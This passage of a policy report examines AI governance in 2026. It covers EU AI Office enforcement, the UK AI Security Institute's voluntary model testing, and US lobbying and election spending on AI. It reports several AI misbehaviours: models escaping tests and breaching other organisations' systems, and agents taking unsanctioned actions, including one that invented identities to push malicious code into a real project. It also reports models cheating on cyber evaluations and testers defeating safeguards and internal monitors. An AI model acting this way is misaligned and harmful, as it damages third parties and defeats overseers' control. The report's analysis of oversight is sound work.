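The Office used its new powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes that the Office's approach had been very cooperative until then.

The Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these developers stopped people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave to outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they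 monitored models after release.

At first Virkkunen would not name the recipients. In October she said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, as Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the Office documents about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The Office found the documents insufficient and followed up with formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

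The Commission later asked more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, citing a Commission spokesperson). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. California says OpenAI refused to fully answer its question about the number of incidents. OpenAI may find it harder to refuse the Commission, because a misleading or incomplete answer can lead to a fine.

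OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to the Commission. In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission was "currently assessing" their answers and had so far only sent requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has not accused either company of breaking the law.

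The first stage worked, in that the Office had received written answers from both companies within four months of gaining its powers. But it would still need an evaluation, a witness or another regulator's findings to check whether those answers were complete.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

The legal basis for a case is less certain because the AI Act exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during testing. A recital in the Act, published by the Future of Life Institute, states that the law should not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research, or to research, testing and development of commercial models until a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The Commission's guide, *Scope and objectives*, also describes development work before a model's release as outside the law.

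Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Scannell thinks that lawmakers never imagined agents escaping from tests and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting a model into service.

An anonymous Commission official said that the Office would not police testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates globally, and its breach affected EU customers. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which gives a fuller account of the Euronews report.

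The comparison is a good argument for changing the law but a weak argument about what the current law means. The exemption ends when a company supplies a model or puts it to use, both of which are deliberate acts. OpenAI did not decide to let its model into Hugging Face's systems, and the exemption does not mention a model's effects.

The Commission has better arguments. Bloomberg's sources suggested one, that the incidents could show that risk assessment failed during internal research. Both companies sell other models in the EU and must assess the risk of losing control of them. If OpenAI's staff missed a breakout for days, the Office can reasonably ask whether the company adequately assesses the models it sells. The breach would then be evidence in a case about those models, and the exemption would matter much less.

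It may also matter which model escaped. An internal prototype led the attack, but Stan writes that two models broke out, one of them OpenAI's flagship, Sol. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in the EU at the time, it could hardly describe the test as research that came before Sol's release. A developer that uses an unreleased model for its ordinary work has also arguably put it into service, but that argument would not cover a model that was only being tested.

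If Scannell's reading prevails, the AI Act will have the same weakness as SB 53 on unreleased models. The information requests show that a regulator can still make progress if the companies answer. A company that wanted to test the exemption could refuse, arguing that the Office may request only what it needs to assess compliance with the Act, and that the Act does not apply to unreleased models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have tried this.

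### Where the Office depends on the companies

The Office still gets most of its information from the developers. In a letter summarised by Uuk, the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain told EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check declarations such as how much computing power a developer used and how its models performed in safety tests. They also wanted the Commission to be ready to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

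The companies also helped write the standard by which the Office judges them. The general-purpose AI code of practice, completed in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties on transparency, copyright and safety. On its *European AI Office* page, the Commission describes such codes as the product of cooperation with "leading AI developers, the scientific community and other experts". Independent experts chosen by the Commission wrote the drafts. Companies, academics and civil society groups could all attend the plenary meetings and comment on each draft. Because developers would have to follow the code, they also met the drafters in separate workshops.

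This gave developers an obvious opportunity to weaken the code. But a developer that has signed the code cannot rewrite it alone, whereas SB 53 lets developers rewrite their own frameworks.

Signing the code is voluntary. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but Meta had not. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised signatories "increased trust", and that other developers can expect more requests and more detailed questions. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

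Trusting signatories saves a small Office a lot of work, but it assumes that a company's signature is evidence of how it behaves. The two companies whose models broke into other organisations this summer had both signed, but the Office, to its credit, still questioned them.

Third, the Office depends on outside evaluators. It has so few technical staff that it will often have to appoint experts to test models for it, and Christoph describes the pool of qualified outside experts as even smaller than the Office's own. Many of the most experienced groups, such as Apollo Research and METR, also work with the developers.

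Before appointing an expert, the procedural rules require the Commission to consider any ownership, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer, and any contract between them in at least the previous 12 months. The rules do not ban experts with such ties. Strict screening might exclude the people who know the most, but with loose screening the Commission would be relying on evaluators whose next contract could come from the company they were judging.

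### What the Office can use instead

The Office's scientific panel of 60 independent experts is the best answer to the shortage. The panel can send the Office a formal alert about a systemic risk, which can trigger an evaluation, and it can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The Commission can also appoint panel members as evaluators without advertising the job. When Virkkunen met the panel in October, its members warned that leading developers were building more powerful models with inadequate security and that many incidents might be going unreported. However, the members are part-time advisers, and the Commission can decline their requests.

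People inside the companies may be more useful. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool that people who work with AI providers can use to report violations. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only certain safety staff, but this tool is also open to others, so an engineer in another department could use it to report a warning that managers had ignored. But a secure channel cannot stop an employer from working out who used it, and the exemption for testing might mean that what the engineer reports is not a violation.

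The public can use a separate tool to complain about AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a chatbot built by the company that made the underlying model. Companies that build products on AI models have their own channel for complaints about the models themselves. If such a complaint leads to a case, the Commission must hear the complaining company's views before closing the case. The procedural rules give campaign groups no similar right, and only the accused company can see the file.

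A group like the Midas Project could therefore send the Office a tip but would have no formal role after that. This falls well short of Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism. If the Office settled a case privately by accepting a developer's commitments, no outside group would be present. The Advisory Forum, where companies and non-profits advise the Commission together, is the closest civil society comes to a formal role. In November its members elected two chairs, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, and the other from a Portuguese AI company. The Office briefs the Forum on its enforcement work, but the Forum has no say in whether the Commission opens a case against OpenAI.

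## How the UK AI Security Institute gets access to models

When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test it. The institute published its findings six days later, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Anthropic did not agree to share the model with the European Commission until June. Yet the institute has no legal power to demand models, documents or answers, so it can test a new model before release only if the developer agrees.

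### A start-up inside a ministry

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced the institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In 2025 the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and told it to concentrate on the most serious risks. *Letter AI Security Institute*, which explained the change, ruled out work on "bias or freedom of speech".

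The AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million a year, according to its website. Transformer reports that it had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. By spring 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, according to its parent department's annual report (DSIT 2026). The New York Times's figure of roughly 100 for the whole workforce probably covers only the technical staff. The EU AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people.

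Staff below the senior leadership of the AI Security Institute can earn up to £145,000 a year. According to its careers page, the institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to the base salary, which raises pay above normal civil service levels. AI companies still pay far more, but The New York Times found that many staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a government "tour of duty". The institute can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, whereas the EU office can hire only EU citizens.

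Several of the institute's leaders came from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025 (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become chief scientist. Ian Hogarth, the chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining.

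There seems to be no public count of how many staff leave the institute for AI companies. Its careers page now describes Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director, but doesn't say where they went. The number matters because an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### What an access agreement covers

DSIT says the institute has access agreements with "the major frontier developers", which it does not name, and has tested more than 30 models. In July, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had given the institute recent core models before release, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). He did not mention xAI or Meta. Six months earlier, he had declined to tell an MP whether OpenAI,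 Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their latest models, replying that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

The detailed terms of the agreements are not public. Some can be partly inferred from the tests that the institute has described.

| Term | What the published tests show | What is not public |
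| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | The institute has tested snapshots taken before release | Whether a developer must provide the final version |
| Notice | Some tests took place before release | How many days or weeks the institute gets |
| Safeguards | The institute has tested models with their cyber safeguards disabled | Whether it has a right to such versions |
| Redaction | Nothing | What a developer may remove from a report |
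| Publication | The institute publishes some results and keeps others private | Who has the final say |

Developers keep changing a model until its release, and often afterwards, so a pre-release test may describe a somewhat different model from the one customers use. For example, after publishing its pre-release results for Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute received a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the model).

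Accounts also differ on how much the institute learns about how developers build their models. The New York Times says its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, while the institute claims "privileged access" to companies' "development approaches". Both could be true if, for example, a developer explained how it tests its safeguards but kept its training data secret.

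The institute sees much more than the public does in at least one area. According to its own summary of its work, it has been trying to defeat the internal monitors that AI companies use to catch misbehaving models. When the Midas Project questioned broadly similar safeguards at OpenAI, it had only published documents to rely on.

### What the institute learned about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 December 2026, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) cautions that the network had no active defenders and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

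The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so outsiders could not have obtained this result from the public versions. If a public version refuses to attack a network, a researcher cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or the safeguards are blocking it. The difference matters because safeguards can fail. Earlier in the year, the institute's testers got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in only about six hours.

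The test also gave the government its own evidence about a model that OpenAI had rated "critical" for cybersecurity. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. But both models were already on sale when the results came out. The institute may have privately warned OpenAI or ministers earlier, but the public cannot check whether it did.

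Testing models without safeguards is also risky. Between 25 and 28 July, days after OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, agents that the institute had given internet access took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs in its cyber tests. In the worst incident, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm. The institute itself disclosed what had happened, and in October it described changes to its security.

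### Has a finding ever stopped a release?

The best-documented effect of the institute's work is that developers fix flaws in their models. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, told The New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. There seems to be no public case of the institute's findings leading a developer to delay or cancel a release.

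Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards for general use, in June 2026. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, a member said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of both Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch. The member said that some of these could allow people to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model "regardless" (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models but did not confirm or deny the rest. The system worked as intended if Anthropic fixed the flaws before launch, but if it did not, the institute could do nothing about it.

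Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The order stemmed partly from a dispute over a possible way around the model's safeguards, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled its two most advanced models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 1 July, according to the University of Surrey. A concern about safeguards therefore helped take a model off the market, but through export controls rather than a voluntary agreement. No public evidence shows that the British tests prompted the order.

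The order also exposed a weakness in Britain's position, because the institute is a foreign body that depends on American companies. It is unclear whether the institute lost access during those weeks. In July, a House of Commons committee warned that the UK "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access to advanced AI, as the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) notes.

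There seems to be no public record of a developer refusing the institute access outright, though a refusal would be hard to spot because the government is reluctant to name participants. The MP Anneliese Dodds complained in May that the institute's pre-release work had not prevented Grok from producing sexualised images (Hansard). It is unclear whether xAI had ever let the institute test Grok's image tool. Because the system is voluntary, developers can decline testing, and those with poor safeguards have the most to lose by taking part.

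### The American counterpart

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works in much the same way with far less money. It will receive about $10 million this year, compared with the British institute's £66 million (about $88 million).

CAISI nevertheless has a longer public list of partners. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic have been renegotiated and remain in force, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). HPCwire's *Commerce's CAISI Signs Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Testing Pacts* reports that CAISI will also receive model versions with safeguards removed.

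The renegotiated agreements reflect instructions from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains. Lutnick has also made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for this work. That role should make tests easier to arrange, but it also gives CAISI a second reason to keep developers happy.

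The timing suggests that fear of regulation may have encouraged the companies to sign. A day before CAISI announced the new agreements, news reports said the White House was considering requiring developers to get models cleared before release. But negotiations with three companies must have begun before those reports appeared. The executive order that followed provided only for voluntary access.

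### Does needing consent make an evaluator timid?

The institute needs developers' permission to test their unreleased models, which gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing them. A developer that has been embarrassed can decline to share its next model, or share it two days before launch instead of two weeks. The institute's staff can foresee this without the developer making a threat. Losing access would also hurt recruitment, since the institute advertises work with pre-release models as a benefit of the job.

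The institute can do little except publish if a developer behaves badly, unlike the regulator in Ayres and Braithwaite's game. Ministers have also made good relations with developers part of the institute's purpose. In the June debate, the minister said that the institute had early access to models because developers respected it.

The institute's public record suggests that it is fairly willing to criticise developers. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Two months later it published results for GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off, so OpenAI seems to have kept cooperating despite the criticism.

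This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the institute keeps much of its research private, so the public could not tell if it had softened or withheld a finding. Second, most of its published criticism is about how models behave, which developers may tolerate more easily than criticism of their decisions. A report that a model is extremely good at hacking may even impress some customers. The evidence would be stronger if the institute publicly advised against a release and still received the developer's next model.

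Another test would be to compare the institute's reports on models it needs permission to test with its reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download. It has tested several open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro. If it consistently described similar flaws more harshly in these models, that would suggest that needing permission affects its judgement. Nobody seems to have made this comparison.

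Defenders of voluntary access reply that evaluators learn more from a company that trusts them than from one that is compelled to cooperate. A company under a legal order may hand over only what the order specifies and have lawyers check every answer. A willing company can explain odd results, help testers bring out a model's full abilities and show them systems they did not know to ask about. The institute's work on companies' internal monitors supports this argument, because no British law would have required the companies to allow it.

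Britain got access to Mythos well before the EU, but this is weaker evidence for voluntary access than it appears. The Commission could not compel developers to provide access until August 2026, so at the time both depended on the developer's agreement. Britain's advantage may have come from its technical staff or its links with the intelligence agencies. Legally, the Commission can now demand as much access as a developer's own employees have, which is more than the institute seems to get. The two approaches can't be properly compared until the Commission uses that power.

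It is therefore plausible, but unproven, that the institute stays quiet because it needs developers' consent to access their models. It can advise a developer to reduce a risk it finds, but the developer can ignore the advice. Ritchie makes this point in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, in response to people who think the institute already protects the public.

### Proposals for legal powers

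The government has so far declined to give the institute legal powers. When asked about this in July 2025, it said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)), and it gave much the same answer in October. In February 2026, Narayan defended this approach before the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). When a member pointed out that medicines need approval before sale but AI models do not, Narayan replied that AI was more like the internet than a medicine, and that the institute could help developers reduce risks before release while regulators enforced the law afterwards.

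By July the minister had softened a little, telling Parliament that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. Five days later the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm (MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026)). But when members of the Lords asked about AI legislation on 16 July, the government pointed to a bill meant to make regulation support economic growth (Hansard). In September, speakers at an event in Parliament called for licences for advanced AI and a "statutory footing" for the AI Security Institute (Figueiredo's *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (2026)), which still has no statutory powers.

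Putting the institute on a statutory footing might only make it harder for ministers to close it, or to change its remit as they did in 2025. A power to compel access would matter most for developers that do not volunteer, although it could not easily override an American export ban. Only a power to block releases would have let the institute stop Fable 5, and using that power would strain its friendly relations with developers much more. The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal might avoid some of that strain by giving the powers to a separate regulator. Developers might still tell the AI Security Institute less if they expected it to pass what it learned to the regulator.

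A more powerful institute would also need closer supervision, and Parliament has already had trouble arranging to meet it. In July 2026, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The committee waited almost two months for a reply, which offered a date when Parliament was in recess.

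## Lobbying and elections in the United States

Regulators have only the powers that legislators give them, so AI developers and their critics both try to influence legislation. Opponents of regulation won their clearest US victory in 2024, when California's governor vetoed an AI bill. In 2026, AI investors and executives spent tens of millions of dollars on the midterm elections, with much less success.

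### How SB 1047 became SB 53

Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training such a model, and barred them from releasing the model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure.

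Three non-profits sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations opposed it. Nancy Pelosi and eight other Democratic members of Congress from California also opposed it. Opponents argued that the bill would hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models and would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models, which developers cannot recall once people have downloaded them.

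It is hard to say what each side spent, because California requires organisations to report their lobbying costs and the bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each bill.

Wiener narrowed SB 1047 in August 2024, partly in response to suggestions from Anthropic. He dropped a proposed new regulator and the criminal penalties for lying to it, and largely barred the attorney general from suing unless harm had occurred or was imminent. Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The legislature passed it by a wide margin, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

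Newsom wrote in his veto message that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. He asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report when he wrote SB 53. One version of SB 53 still required outside audits, starting in 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement shortly before the final votes in September 2025. Winshell describes the resulting law as one that trades away safety and liability provisions.

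| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed if the developer follows its own framework |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | Usually 15 days |
| Damage that counts as catastrophic | At least $500 million | Over $1 billion |
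| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

The smallest model that SB 1047 covered would have cost $100 million to train, so its developer could have been fined up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a second. Those fines applied only if the violation had caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. SB 53's fines are much smaller but easier to impose, because the attorney general can seek one from a large developer merely for ignoring its own framework.

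It is difficult to prove that lobbying caused the veto, but Newsom's stated reasons do not explain it very well. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. If he was mainly worried about small models, he had the same reason to veto both bills. He might have thought that leaving out small models mattered less in a law that mostly requires disclosure. But the more obvious difference is that SB 53 requires much less of the companies, and Anthropic endorsed it before he signed.

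### Who paid for the midterm campaigns

Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs led the fight over AI in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws such as SB 53. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

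Leading the Future reported $80.8 million in donations, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's tracker of federal filings. About 93% came from three sources. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. This concentration of donations is what one would expect from Olson's argument about small groups.

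The network says it has raised much more than that. It told NOTUS that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, and by April it had announced over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). These totals include non-profit affiliates, one of which, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. The public therefore cannot tell who gave roughly $60 million, or whether the network has received all of it. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Intercept, which found that the network had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

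Public First's money is harder to trace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated non-profit on the condition that the money not go towards elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). If every gift carried that condition, other donors must have paid for most of Public First's campaigns. The condition may not matter much in practice, because a group whose research and advertising are already paid for can spend its other donations on candidates.

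Smaller groups also took part. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen funded You Can Push Back, which focuses mainly on AI regulation. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, campaigned for stronger rules. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers and leading individuals had given over $180 million to super PACs and non-profits by September. This total combines giving by OpenAI, Anthropic and their allies.

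AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, with $50.2 million helping Democrats and $28.8 million helping Republicans, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). Leading the Future spent $37.6 million of this, and other groups spent about $41 million. Not all of that $41 million came from supporters of regulation, but they were clearly not heavily outspent. They also had rich backers, and one of the most important was an AI developer.

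### What the election money bought

The amounts below come from Sataua (2026), *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, and White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Each network's total includes its party arms.

| Race | AI money | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
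| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
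| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

Each network got the final result it wanted in two of its five races here. Leading the Future had copied its strategy from Fairshake, a group of cryptocurrency super PACs that builds up a large fund, punishes candidates who favour regulation and rewards friends in both parties. Its most important success was the defeat of Bores, a state legislator who was an obvious target because he had co-written New York's RAISE Act.

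But the victory did little for the network's policy aims, because Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. It is also not clear that money decided the race, since Public First spent almost twice as much and its candidate still lost. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ...". A legislator considering sponsoring an AI bill might conclude from this race that doing so attracts $8 million of attack ads, or $15 million of help.

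Spending fell after the primary. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, although it had $34 million available. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told The Intercept that the companies had underestimated how much people despise data centres, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI models.

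*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Spending in a safe seat can earn the winner's gratitude and makes a super PAC's record look better, but it cannot change the result. Fairshake claimed that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that they had won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

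Leading the Future's money became an issue in the South Carolina campaign. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. Estimates of the network's spending there range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million, depending on the date and the committees included. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

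Altman may be right, but the results are weaker evidence for this than they look. White's most striking figure is that crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, but $64 million of the $74.7 million that backed the losing side was crypto money in Ohio. It was also a very good year for Democrats, who won control of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with some of their success. However, most of the Republicans that either AI network supported in close races lost, including candidates Public First had backed as friends of regulation, so party explains the pattern better than AI policy does. Separating the two effects would require comparing Republicans who took AI money with similar Republicans who did not.

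Leading the Future, the AI network that copied Fairshake, still has just over $20 million, which it can use to threaten legislators before the next election. White argues that Fairshake's power in Congress came largely from fear, and that its losses have weakened it. The same is probably true of Leading the Future. SB 53, one of the state laws that Leading the Future wants Congress to override, was still in force in the autumn.

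### Why residents beat the data centres

On the same day, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Most would restrict construction. The industry lost 40 of them. Its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

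Residents could find out what a data centre might do to them without a system card or an inspector, an advantage that people who worry about AI usually lack. Opponents talked about utility bills, water and air pollution, which people can judge from their own homes and from the experience of other towns. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed data centres in their local area, mainly because of concerns about the environment and their quality of life.

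The residents also largely avoided the free-rider problem, because a data centre's costs fall mainly on one community, where each household may have hundreds or thousands of dollars at stake. Somebody still has to organise, but that takes neighbours little time or money, and voting takes almost none.

In a direct vote, the industry also could not use its usual tactics of defeating a bill's sponsor in a primary or persuading a governor to veto it. Each measure covered only one subject, so voters did not have to weigh data centres against abortion, taxes and other issues, as they do when electing a senator.

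The record of 40 out of 41 still overstates the residents' strength. Opponents usually have to gather signatures or win over a local council to get a vote, so measures tend to appear where opposition is already strong. The count leaves out towns that welcomed a data centre or didn't hear about it in time.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders object that fights like these do not reduce the companies' wider power. A developer that cannot build in one town can look for another, and the first town has no say over what the developer trains there, how long it tests the model or whom it lets inspect it. Politicians might even find it convenient to restrict data centres, because this responds to public anger without requiring them to regulate the models.

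This objection is right about the direct effects of the ballot measures, but it may underrate their indirect effects. Developers need enormous amounts of computing power, so if enough places refuse data centres, this could slow developers down or make expansion more expensive. Local anger also spread to a national race in South Carolina. Leading the Future evidently took the problem seriously enough to set up a separate super PAC, Building the Future, just to support candidates who favour data centres. It is unclear whether any of this will lead to better monitoring of AI models, since a voter who wants cheaper electricity has no particular reason to care about safety frameworks.

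### Two studies of capture in AI policy

Experts interviewed before the 2026 campaign did not think elections were the most important way to influence policy, though they are the most visible. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

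| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would cost America an AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs |
| Information management | 9 | Disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Dismissing outside experts as out of date |
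| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Promising to fund candidates who oppose regulation |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delaying the work of standards bodies |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending an agency more comments than it can assess |

Interviewees also discussed other channels of influence, such as the "revolving door" of people who move between government and industry. Several channels work without changing anyone's mind about a particular bill. One former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details because they know far more about them than anyone else in the room.

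Wei and colleagues say capture has occurred only if a policy goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. Most of the experts they interviewed did not think American AI policy met this definition, but they worried that it might, mostly because of rules that were too weak. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, the kind of capture Stigler would have expected. One expert thought building barriers to entry was irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

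The counts measure how often a channel came up, not how much difference it made. Showing interviewees a list probably also led them to mention some channels they would not otherwise have thought of. The researchers chose the interviewees partly for convenience and did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The ranking also predates the 2026 campaign. Experts in only four interviews considered donations important at the time, and one more expert expected them to become so, which the campaign has confirmed.

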